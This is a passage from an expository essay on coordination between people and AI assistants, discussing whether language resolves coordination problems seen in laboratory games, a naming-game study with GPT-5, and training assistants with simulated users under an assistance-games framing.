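The strongest objection to applying laboratory results to AI assistants is that the players were mostly strangers who couldn't talk. A language model user can solve the editing problem by typing "restructure this". The experiments support much of this objection. Messages led most pairs to the better equilibrium in the stag hunt, and one conversation greatly increased cooperation with an AI. When people know what they want and can say it in ordinary words, coordinating with an assistant is probably easier than the results from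 silent games suggest.

But those players knew what to talk about because the experimenters had shown them the payoffs. A person who doesn't know that the assistant can restructure reports has no reason to ask. Someone who thinks the result would be worth less than 0.4 has no reason to ask either, even if they are certain that the assistant would do it. Talking about what each player will do doesn't resolve their doubt about the value of the help.

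The assistant can suggest restructuring, which helps a person who hadn't thought of it. A person who doubts that restructuring helps may need to see an example, which a free trial can provide. Once they have seen one report improve from 0.4 to 1, they know what to ask for.

Language doesn't guarantee understanding, either. In the naming game of Jones and colleagues, a person and GPT-5 could write whatever they liked and knew exactly which figure they had to describe, but they still did much worse than two people. People also wrote longer descriptions for the AI than for other people, which may have made it harder to settle on short names. Most requests, unlike descriptions of unfamiliar figures, use words that both sides already know, so the result is most relevant to work for which a pair has to invent its own terms.

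Training an assistant with simulated users could make it very good at conventions that people don't share. In the naming game, two copies of GPT-5 learned to communicate almost perfectly, but GPT-5 and a person did not. Laidlaw and colleagues propose a form of this training that extends assistance games to language models. Each message counts as an action, and another language model plays the human, possibly after further training on real conversations. Developers can check for the problem by testing the assistant with real people over many rounds and measuring whether each pair improves.
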